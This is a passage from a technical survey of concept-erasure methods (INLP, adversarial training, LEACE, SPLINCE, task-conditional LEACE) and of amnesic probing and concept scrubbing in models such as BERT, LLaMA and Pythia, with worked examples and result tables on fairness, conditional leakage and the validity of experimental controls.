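Gradient reversal has a related problem. Suppose an encoder reduces each biography to one number, which both the profession classifier and the adversary use. The biographies come in four equally common kinds, again written as $(g, m)$: female nurses at $(1, 1)$, male surgeons at $(-1, -1)$, male nurses at $(-1, 5)$ and female surgeons at $(1, -5)$.

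An encoder that outputs $m$ separates nurses from surgeons perfectly with a margin of 1, and one that outputs $(g + m)/\sqrt{2}$ does so with a margin of 1.41. Both outputs are positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, so an adversary that predicts gender from the sign is right half the time. The main task favours the second encoder, and the adversary's accuracy does not reveal that this encoder depends on gender. Changing the gender cues in a female nurse's biography so that $g$ goes from 1 to −1 would reduce the encoder's output from 1.41 to 0.

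Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder exists whenever the main task meets the conditions of their lemma. Under further assumptions about how well the property predicts the main-task label on the hardest examples, this encoder also does better than the clean encoder on the combined objective. Training would therefore move away from the clean encoder even if it started there.

### INLP damages classifiers that never used the property

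Kumar and colleagues then dropped these assumptions and tested both methods on four data sets:

| Data | Main task | Target property |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence |
| Tweets (PAN16) | Did the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Tweets (AAE) | Sentiment | Author's race, inferred from dialect and location |
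| Synthetic sentences | Is there a number word? | Sentence length |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for the first three and added up GloVe vectors for the synthetic sentences. They varied the correlation $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the two labels match, from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1 (identical labels).

The INLP experiment started with *clean* classifiers, trained on data in which the property never varied, so nothing in training encouraged them to use it. The MultiNLI classifier, for example, was trained only on pairs without negation words. It was then frozen, and INLP was run on data with a chosen correlation. An ideal removal method would leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

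On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every value of $\kappa$ above 0.5. On both sets of tweets, its accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of $\kappa$, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Refitting the main-task classifier after each projection gave similar results. A drop in accuracy after INLP therefore doesn't prove that the model used the property.

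With $\kappa = 0.8$, a probe can use main-task features to predict the property with 80% accuracy even if the property's own features are absent. Under the usual stopping rule, INLP will therefore keep removing directions until it has destroyed the main-task information as well. Stopping earlier, when main-task accuracy starts to drop, can leave a classifier that depends on the property more than it did at the start. On the synthetic sentences with $\kappa = 0.8$, accuracy started to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability of a number word by about 25 percentage points.

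Some of these tests were harsher than others. When $\kappa = 1$, the two labels are identical, so no method that relies on labels alone could remove one property and keep the other. For the three real data sets, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data. A fully trained probe might have found a better direction.

### The spuriousness score

A classifier that relies on a correlated property will make more mistakes on examples that break the correlation. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a *spuriousness score*. On MultiNLI, the minority examples $S_{\min}$ are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. The score compares a classifier $f$ with a clean one on these examples:

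$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(S_{\min})}\,\right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority examples right and an ordinary classifier gets 60%, the ordinary classifier's score is $|1 - 0.6/0.8| = 0.25$. If removing the property raises the ordinary classifier's accuracy on those examples to 76%, its score falls to 0.05.

The score is useful for fairness because it measures whether the classifier depends on the property, rather than whether someone could still find the property in the vectors. It has to be read alongside overall accuracy, though, because a classifier that guesses at random would score $|1 - 0.5/0.8| = 0.375$ here without using the property.

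Kumar and colleagues checked the score on the synthetic sentences, where they could vary the length and measure how much the prediction changed. The score's correlation with that change was 0.83 at one level of label noise and 0.95 at another. Judging by the p-values, each correlation comes from only about six data points.

They then used the score to test adversarial training, with the adversary weight that worked best out of a range from 0.00001 to 2. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation, but the score stayed well above zero. It did not significantly lower the score on the two sets of tweets. On the synthetic sentences, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the classifier depend less on sentence length.

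In another test, Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean classifier, and the classifier's spuriousness score rose. The adversary may not have caused the increase, because using the property helped the classifier fit the new training data. Ordinary training on the same data might also have raised the score.

### How far the argument extends

The theory covers frozen, neatly separated features and maximum-margin classifiers. The experiments are more realistic but test only INLP and adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways.

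LEACE came out a year later and trains no probe, but it can mix features too. Let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and $Y$ be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, with the same 80% and 20% as before. Suppose a vector's two coordinates are simply $(Z, Y)$. Women average $(1, 0.8)$ and men average $(0, 0.2)$, so the difference is $(1, 0.6)$. LEACE works out to subtracting $(Z - 0.5) \times (1, 0.6)$. This gives everyone the same first coordinate, and apart from a constant the second becomes

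$$x = Y - 0.6Z$$

The second coordinate used to depend only on profession, and now it depends on gender as well.

This can harm a classifier that keeps its old weights by creating a gender gap in its errors. Suppose the profession coordinate also contains normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which doesn't change the edit. Before the edit, a classifier that predicts "nurse" when the coordinate is above 0.5 misses about 5% of nurses of either gender. After LEACE, female nurses average 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so the classifier misses 25% of the women and less than 1% of the men.

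### Balancing the data or protecting the main task

One remedy is to add a training term that protects a specific property, as CausaLM does. This term requires labels for the protected property and doesn't protect anything else correlated with the property being removed.

Another option is to fit the edit on a balanced sample in which the target property and the main task are unrelated. With 1,000 examples and $\kappa = 0.8$, a researcher would keep 100 from each of the four label combinations and discard the other 600. With $\kappa = 0.95$, only 100 examples would remain in total. In the LEACE example, balancing changes the difference between the averages from $(1, 0.6)$ to $(1, 0)$, so the edit deletes the gender coordinate and leaves profession unchanged. On the original data, profession will unavoidably still predict gender with 80% accuracy.

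Kumar and colleagues' results support balancing the data, because the MultiNLI classifier still worked after INLP only when $\kappa = 0.5$. But even with balanced data, the classifier of synthetic sentences failed after too many projections.

They also suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the property and giving both texts in a pair the same representation. This avoids the probe, but someone has to write the pairs or find rules that generate them. They add that when the goal is a fair classifier, it may be better to constrain its predictions than its representations.

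*MANCE* changes each vector in small steps that make a classifier worse at predicting the property, and restricts every step to directions in which natural representations vary. Keeping the edited vectors realistic is meant to protect correlated information. This may reduce how much of it is lost, but if gender and profession vary together in natural text, a realistic edit could still change both.

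### SPLINCE: preserving covariance with the main task

SPLINCE, the method from Holstege and colleagues, adds a second constraint to LEACE. With $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the covariance between the representation and the target property, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for its covariance with the main-task label, the edit $P$ must satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

The first is the constraint that LEACE already meets. The second leaves the covariance with the main task exactly as it was. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that this is stricter than preserving only the covariance's size, because the direction has to stay the same too. Among all the edits that meet both constraints, SPLINCE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change:

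$$P = W^{+} V (U^\top V)^{-1} U^\top W$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix from LEACE. The columns of $U$ span the directions perpendicular to the property's covariance after whitening. The columns of $V$ span the directions the edit leaves unchanged, namely the main task's covariance and everything perpendicular to both covariances. The formula works only if the two covariances don't overlap. If the property and the main-task label are identical, no edit can meet both constraints.

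In the example with coordinates $(Z, Y)$, the property's covariance points along $(1, 0.6)$ and the main task's along $(0.6, 1)$. Leaving out constants, the two methods give

$$\text{LEACE: } (0,\; 1) \times (Y - 0.6Z), \qquad \text{SPLINCE: } (0.94,\; 1.56) \times (Y - 0.6Z)$$

LEACE lowers the second coordinate's covariance with profession from 0.25 to 0.16, and SPLINCE restores it to 0.25 by stretching the vector. But both methods keep the same single number, $Y - 0.6Z$, so a new classifier can compensate for the stretching by changing its weights.

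LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE delete the same directions, so by a theorem of Holstege and colleagues, a linear last layer refitted without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after any of them. In their experiments, the differences between the methods disappeared as they weakened the penalty.

One experiment compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL on biographies, where the main task was to recognise professors and the target property was gender. It raised the combined share of male professors and female non-professors from 50% to 90% of examples, then refitted the classifier with a penalty. At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the covariance with the main task (measured by squared length) and SAL kept 0.1%. On test data with no correlation between gender and profession, SPLINCE was more accurate than either, both overall and in the group with the lowest accuracy of the four, and its advantage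 grew with the correlation in the training data. Results were similar on comments in three languages, where the main task was to detect toxicity and the target property was language.

With all 28 professions, where the correlation with gender is weaker, there was no significant difference after refitting. Without refitting, LEACE and SPLINCE both reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SAL.

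Holstege and colleagues tested a frozen last layer using Llama models and prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They removed the stereotype score and tried to preserve the definitional score. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

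| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than the others. But it made the factual effect stronger than in the original Llama 2 model and weaker than in the original Llama 3. Editing the last nine layers of Llama 2 raised the factual effect to 78, five times its original value. Preserving covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour, and experiments meant to explain the model should include a check for such amplification.

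In another test, the models had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to when the answer might contradict a stereotype. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods for two of three Llama models, but it did worse as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers. They acknowledge having no theory of when preserving covariance should help.

### Conditional leakage

Even after SPLINCE, women and men can have the same average overall but different averages within a profession. The fairness experiment with LEACE had the same problem. In the example, $x = Y - 0.6Z$ averages 0.2 for both women and men, but women are 0.6 below men of the same profession (0.4 against 1.0 among nurses). Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore read their gender from $x$ without error.

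He and colleagues call this *conditional leakage*, meaning that the representation reveals information about the property beyond what the main-task label reveals. Their analysis also gives its size. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of women and men who are nurses, and suppose a linear score puts nurses $d$ points above surgeons in both genders. If women and men have the same average score overall, women must average $(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,d$ points below men of the same profession. The gap grows with the strength of the correlation and with how well the score separates the professions. SPLINCE can't avoid this gap because it is designed to keep the professions apart.

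Stronger removal doesn't help either. He et al. prove that if gender and profession are correlated, a representation that is fully independent of gender but still carries information about profession must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession. This applies to nonlinear methods such as Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder whenever they achieve that independence.

Their alternative, *task-conditional LEACE*, equalises the average representations of women and men within each profession instead of overall. In the example, it deletes $Z$ and leaves $Y$ unchanged. The overall averages still differ, but only because more women are nurses. Fitting the edit requires gender and profession labels for every example, but applying it requires no labels. When both labels are binary, the edit removes at most two directions.

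He and colleagues tested it on vectors of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the target property was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The results are AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. For the last two rows, they compared only images with the same diagnosis.

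| | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube given diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube given diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE greatly reduced a linear classifier's performance on the diagnosis, and the task-conditional version avoided about three quarters of that loss. The best attacker recovered the property about equally well after either edit. Neither edit is designed to stop nonlinear attackers, and both left a lot of information about the property that such attackers could use.

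A standard audit would have missed this leakage. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, while an attacker with only the LEACE-edited vectors reached 0.804, so someone comparing the two might conclude that the vectors revealed nothing extra. He and colleagues also tried subtracting the average effect of the tube from every vector according to its label, much as the brain studies removed properties. Given the diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for the tube was then 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors.

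The experiment on face photographs covered 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly correlated. The task-conditional version's advantage on the main task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it appeared mainly in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

The right version therefore depends on the purpose as well as the correlation. A developer who thinks the correlation between gender and profession is unfair may want equal averages overall and accept losing some information about profession. If the main-task label may legitimately reveal part of the property, as a diagnosis does here, removal within each class fits better, but it needs enough examples of every combination of label and property. Only about 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and images without a collapsed lung were the ones on which the linear attacker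 did better after the task-conditional edit than after LEACE.

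## Testing whether the model used the property

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and tests whether its predictions get worse. If they do, this suggests that the model used the property. But predictions can also get worse because the removal damaged the representations in general or took out correlated information, so the method needs controls.

### The procedure

Elazar and colleagues developed the method on BERT, with word prediction as the main task. An experiment has seven steps:

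1. Choose a layer and train a probe to predict the property from its vectors. If the probe can't beat the majority-class baseline, there is nothing to test.
2. Fit the edit on labelled vectors. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on the vectors of 100,000 words.
3. Train a new probe on edited vectors to confirm that the property is gone.
4. Run the model on test sentences up to the chosen layer, edit the vectors, and let the remaining layers finish with their original weights.
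5. Compare the predictions with those of the unedited model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, but delete the same number of random directions instead.
7. Give the true labels back and check whether performance recovers.

Step 5 uses two measures. The first is accuracy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities $p$ and its new probabilities $q$, summed over every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

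$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the model originally gives "are" a probability of 80% and "is" 20% after "The keys to the cabinet", and the edit changes these to 60% and 40%. Accuracy stays the same because "are" is still the top word, but the divergence is $0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$, whereas it would be zero if the edit had changed nothing.

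Step 6, the random-direction control, estimates how much harm comes from deleting that many directions, whatever they contain. Step 7 is the gold-label control, which Elazar and colleagues call a selectivity control. They append 32 numbers to each edited vector, with a different pattern for each value of the property, and retrain the output layer to use them. If the model lost only the property, adding the labels should restore its performance.

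An experiment can end in four ways:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Removal does much more harm than random deletion, and the labels repair it | Evidence that the model used the property |
| Removal does much more harm than random deletion, but the labels don't repair it | The edit also removed other useful information, so the drop overstates the property's importance |
| Removal does harm, but no more than random deletion | No evidence either way |
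| Removal does almost no harm | The later layers didn't need what the edit removed |

Even the first result can be misleading if the property is correlated with the main task. INLP can ruin a classifier that never used the property, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Suppose this happens when the property label matches the task label in 80% of examples. Giving the property labels back would let a retrained classifier reach 80% accuracy, because those labels predict the answer. The control would then seem to confirm that the original classifier had used the property.

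The fourth result doesn't prove that the model doesn't need the property, because the property may survive in a form the probe can't detect. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to report whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even, and then removed that property. In one run, after 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe was only 51.4% accurate, close to chance, but the model performed as well as before. Since the property was also the answer the model had to give, the information must have survived in some form.

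### Word prediction in BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer, which is followed only by the output layer. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted a word when it could see that word. The unedited model scored 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Random deletion | Property removed | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
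| Fine part of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

Removing coarse part of speech lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with between 4 and 5 points for random deletion. Supplying the part-of-speech labels restored the lost accuracy. Removing named-entity information had a similar but smaller effect. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, although a probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59%.

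The evidence that the model used grammatical relations is weak. INLP removed so many directions that deleting as many random ones did almost as much damage, and adding the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP must have removed some unrelated features too.

BERT's accuracy on masked words was 57% before any deletion. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random deletion. For grammatical relations, removing the property and random deletion gave the same accuracy, 4.7%, and the same KL divergence, 7.77. INLP had made 820 projections in a space with 768 dimensions, so both edits had erased everything. BERT would then give the same answer for every word, which would sometimes be correct.

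Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy much more on some kinds of masked words than on others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Random deletion alone lowered accuracy on nouns to 39%. There are only a few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one almost identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of possibilities. After the edit, BERT often predicted content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". Among about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. A model that has lost part of speech would be expected to make these errors, and they are more convincing evidence than the overall drop in accuracy.

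### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy doesn't predict a property's importance. They based this on a Spearman rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word-prediction accuracy, which they print as 8.5. This is evidently a percentage, since a correlation can't exceed 1. Recalculating the correlation from their figures gives −0.09.

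This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The losses also depend on the size of the edit. In the table above, the order of the properties by harm is the same as their order by number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance for this reason, but the correlation relies on such a ranking. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could read them well and removing them had no effect.

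In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried a different kind of removal on GPT-2, deleting attention *heads*. Each layer has several heads, which work independently. For each of five properties, they searched for the 96 heads, out of 144, that mattered most for predicting it, and deleted them. The word-prediction loss rose from 3.42 to 6.94 when they deleted 96 random heads, to 7.04 when they deleted the heads for semantic roles (who did what to whom), and to 7.64 when they deleted those for named entities.

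Most of the damage therefore came from losing two thirds of the heads, regardless of which ones. Li and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't reflect importance, but their two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7, and five properties are too few to settle the question.

### The rerun with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiments for three of the six properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy after random deletion and the second is accuracy after removing the property.

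| Random / real removal | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 4.7% / 8.7% | 4.9% / 14.6% | 90.2% / 73.0% |
| Mean projection | 94.0% / 79.5% | 93.9% / 65.4% | 94.1% / 86.9% |
| LEACE | 93.7% / 86.8% | 94.0% / 71.0% | 94.0% / 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, random deletion with INLP did more harm than removing the property itself, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used those two. With the other two methods, random deletion had almost no effect, while removing any of the three properties did clear harm. The results for masked words were similar. With LEACE, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 48.2% after removing grammatical relations, 37.6% after removing fine part of speech and 50.4% after removing coarse part of speech, but stayed above 56% after random deletion.

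The control for INLP removed more dimensions than INLP itself, which probably explains why deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the ones that carry the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted one random direction for each projection INLP had made, 779 for grammatical relations and 765 for fine part of speech. But INLP's projections overlap, so they had reduced the number of independent directions in the test vectors by only 629 and 617, leaving more than 100 in each case. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so deleting 779 of them erases all 768 dimensions, and deleting 765 leaves three.

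A fairer control would delete 629 and 617 random directions. In the original study, BERT scored 56% after 585 random directions were deleted and 12% after 738. If accuracy falls roughly evenly between those points, it would be around 45% under the fairer control, far above the 8.7% and 14.6% that remained after INLP. The original finding that BERT uses these properties would then hold even with INLP. The control should match the number of independent directions rather than the number of projections.

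In the rerun with LEACE, the effects remain but are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points in the original study and 7 with LEACE. The drop shrank from 82 points to 23 for fine part of speech, and from 32 to 4 for coarse part of speech, so most of the original damage came from the removal method. Fine part of speech now has the largest effect. This comparison is fairer than the original one because the two largest edits deleted similar numbers of directions (at most 40 for grammatical relations and 44 for fine part of speech). Even so, removing fine part of speech did three times as much harm as removing grammatical relations.

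LEACE may underestimate the effects, however, because BERT's many-way output layer can use information that a linear probe misses, and because the edit gives that layer a reasonable substitute for the information it deletes. The 7-point drop for grammatical relations measures the effect of removing their linear trace at the last layer, not how much syntax matters to BERT as a whole.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't rerun the experiments on named entities and phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They argue that smaller edits would be unlikely to add much. That is reasonable for phrase boundaries, where even INLP caused no drop. But the original 11-point drop for named entities came from an edit that removed 133 directions, and some of it may have been due to the loss of other information.

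### How good are the controls?

Deleting random directions can change a vector less than deleting the same number of directions that encode the property. Random directions carry an average share of a vector's squared length, so deleting 41 of 768 removes about 5% of it. The directions that separate grammatical relations carry much more. After mean projection, the average cosine similarity between old and new vectors was 0.83, compared with 0.97 for the random control. For an orthogonal projection, this means mean projection removed about 31% of the squared length and the random control about 6%.

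Some of the harm could therefore come from making a larger change. Jiang checked this for edits that delete a single direction, comparing each one with deletions of random directions that carry a similar amount of variance. The random deletions never reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4%. This suggests that the size of a change does little harm by itself, but the models were much smaller than BERT and the edits deleted one direction rather than dozens.

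The gold-label control has a different weakness, which is that the labels can raise accuracy even when nothing has been erased. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels to unedited vectors and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. Full recovery would therefore be 97% or 98%, rather than BERT's original 94.1%. In the rerun, giving the labels back after LEACE raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8%, which is above the original but slightly short of full recovery.

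The control retrains the output layer, and retraining alone might repair much of the damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to alter the output layer to make room for the labels, and that change alone lowered accuracy after LEACE to about 1% or less. The later rise to almost 97% therefore combines the effects of the labels and the retraining. Retraining with shuffled labels would separate them. If accuracy recovered just as well, the recovery would not be evidence that removing the property had caused the harm.

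### Editing one layer at a time

Phrase boundaries may not matter at BERT's last layer because earlier layers have already used them. Elazar and colleagues tested this by editing one layer at a time and running the remaining layers as usual. For masked words, removing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most at layer 6, though these effects were small. Removing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, removing it did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than random deletion did.

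*LEACE* replicates the experiment with visible words, using 18 parts of speech. The LEACE edit did little harm until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions instead of 17, did the most harm at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues argue that this peak is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP deletes so much else. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP and found the peak at layer 11, but they plotted the harm relative to random deletion, which may have subtracted some of the harm caused by deleting other information.

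BERT may use part of speech at other layers too, despite the peak at layer 11, because many later layers may rebuild the property after an early edit. Elazar and colleagues measured this rebuilding by training new probes on the layers above each edit. When they removed coarse part of speech from visible words at one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After edits in the upper half of the network, they lost 17 to 46 points.

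So early edits may do little harm partly because later layers repair them. Repair can't be the whole explanation, because no later layer can repair an edit at layer 12, yet that edit did less harm than one at layer 11 (28 points more than random deletion, compared with 41). When words were masked, BERT was worse at rebuilding the property after early edits. With part of speech removed at layer 2, probes on later layers scored between 33% and 42%, against a baseline of 32%.

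Later layers can restore an erased property very quickly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed an object's spatial extent from every position at the output of one block. After the attention part of the next block, a new linear probe could read it almost as well as before.

### Scrubbing LLaMA and Pythia

Concept scrubbing edits every layer, which prevents this kind of repair, at least for linearly readable information. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size at every layer.

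| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

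Removing part of speech badly harmed every model, while deleting random directions did very little harm. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. SAL did much more harm than LEACE, although both remove the same differences between class averages. Using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of the importance of part of speech, and the random-direction control would not have revealed the error.

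The bottom row is the *unigram baseline*, which ignores the context and gives every token a probability equal to its overall frequency. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline, and with SAL every model did. Belrose and colleagues don't explain why. Losing information can't be the reason, since the baseline uses no information about the context.

The scrubbed models were probably confident and wrong. Suppose a language has two equally common words. A model that ignores the context gives each word 50% and has a loss of 1 bit per word. A damaged model that gives one word 99% every time is still right half the time, but its average loss is 3.3 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits each time it is wrong. The layers of a scrubbed model keep their old weights but receive vectors unlike any in training, so there is no reason to expect the model's confidence to fall with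 its accuracy.

One could test this explanation by multiplying all of a scrubbed model's output scores by a single number, adding a separate constant for each token, and fitting these values on some text. A multiplier of zero with suitable constants gives the unigram baseline, so the best fit can't do worse than the baseline on that text. The resulting drop in loss is the part caused by poor calibration. Any remaining excess over the model's loss before scrubbing is a better estimate of the information the model could no longer use.

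Without this correction, comparisons between models are risky. In the LLaMA family, the harm from LEACE grows with model size, from 1.04 bits in the 7B model to 1.34 in the 30B model. Larger models might rely more on part of speech, but they also have more layers, so LEACE makes more edits, and their effects can build up. The Pythia results follow no clear pattern, since the 6.9B model lost more than the 12B model.

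Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower properties, with checks that scrubbing changes behaviour in the expected way. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran a similar test on small models they had trained to translate English into Japanese or to parse English sentences. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test data, they modified other nouns, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

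The full translation model got 47% of these test sentences right, but Kumon and Yanaka found a part of its network that got 91% right on its own. Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced that part's accuracy to almost zero. They also tested the translation of single content words, which doesn't need syntax. After the same scrubbing, a linear classifier could still translate all the content words in 84% of sentences, down from 88%. This is a useful direct measure of collateral damage, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model could still use the words.

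Kumon and Yanaka then removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, as "in the room" does in the test sentence. Accuracy fell, but by much less. They conclude that the network relies partly on a shortcut that doesn't involve this structure. That may be right, but the network still had general information about phrase boundaries, which it could have used instead. In a version of the task where the phrases modified subjects, removing information about direct objects improved accuracy, especially in parsing, apparently because the network had learned to expect the phrases with direct objects.

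### Checks that newer experiments add

The survey by Barez and colleagues describes amnesic probing as projecting out a single probe direction, but this rarely removes a property. Jiang tested this in 60 runs with small models. In 58 of them, a probe retrained after the deletion scored within 0.02 of its original accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Deleting too few directions can reverse the conclusion. In the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 5%, which seemed to show that they didn't need the property. When Jiang used INLP to delete many directions, this accuracy fell by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The property was the correct answer in both tasks, so a valid test had to show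 that the models used it.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the odd-or-even task and used INLP to delete up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Pythia 160M lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba 130M lost 89%, compared with about 2% and 1% for random deletion. INLP brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of full removal. In the second task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, Pythia lost 42% from random deletion of this many directions alone, which makes that result much harder to interpret.

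INLP can fall short in larger models too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to remove information about whether an answer is correct. After 32 rounds, classifiers could still recover this information from Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B and a 3B Llama model, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. RLACE reduced the AUCs to about 0.5. The study describes the deleted directions as necessary for detecting correctness, but the detector is a classifier trained on the vectors, not the model itself.

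*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) confirms that step 3 needs a new probe. After directions that encode a text's language were removed, the original classifier stopped working, but a new one could still identify the language. In three models, the original classifier also failed badly when the removed directions were chosen without language labels, though it kept working when they were chosen at random.

The same study shows how accuracy alone can mislead. Partly removing ten language directions from Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy on maths problems in eleven languages from 62.8% to 65.8%. This gain seems to have come from the model answering less often in the requested language, rather than from removing information that interfered with its reasoning. The share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

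An edit fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to act as a user with a given attitude to risk. Changing that attitude also changed which colour of phone case the models chose, even when they were told that the user had no colour preference. Removing directions found with rating-scale questions didn't stop this when the models had to choose between two options. The probe in step 3 should therefore run on the same kind of text as the main task.

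Finally, the main task must require the property. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed negation from BERT with LEACE, using random edits of matched size as a control. In one test, the edit at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. Another test, in which BERT scored 96.3% before the edit, showed no specific effect, probably because BERT could do that task without the direction that the edit removed. The paper attributes the result to the high starting score, which it says left no room to detect a drop, but a score of 96.3% has plenty of room to fall.

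## How removal differs from changing the property's value

Experiments on a model's representations can answer three different questions:

1. Can a classifier read the property from the representation?
2. Does this model's output depend on the property?
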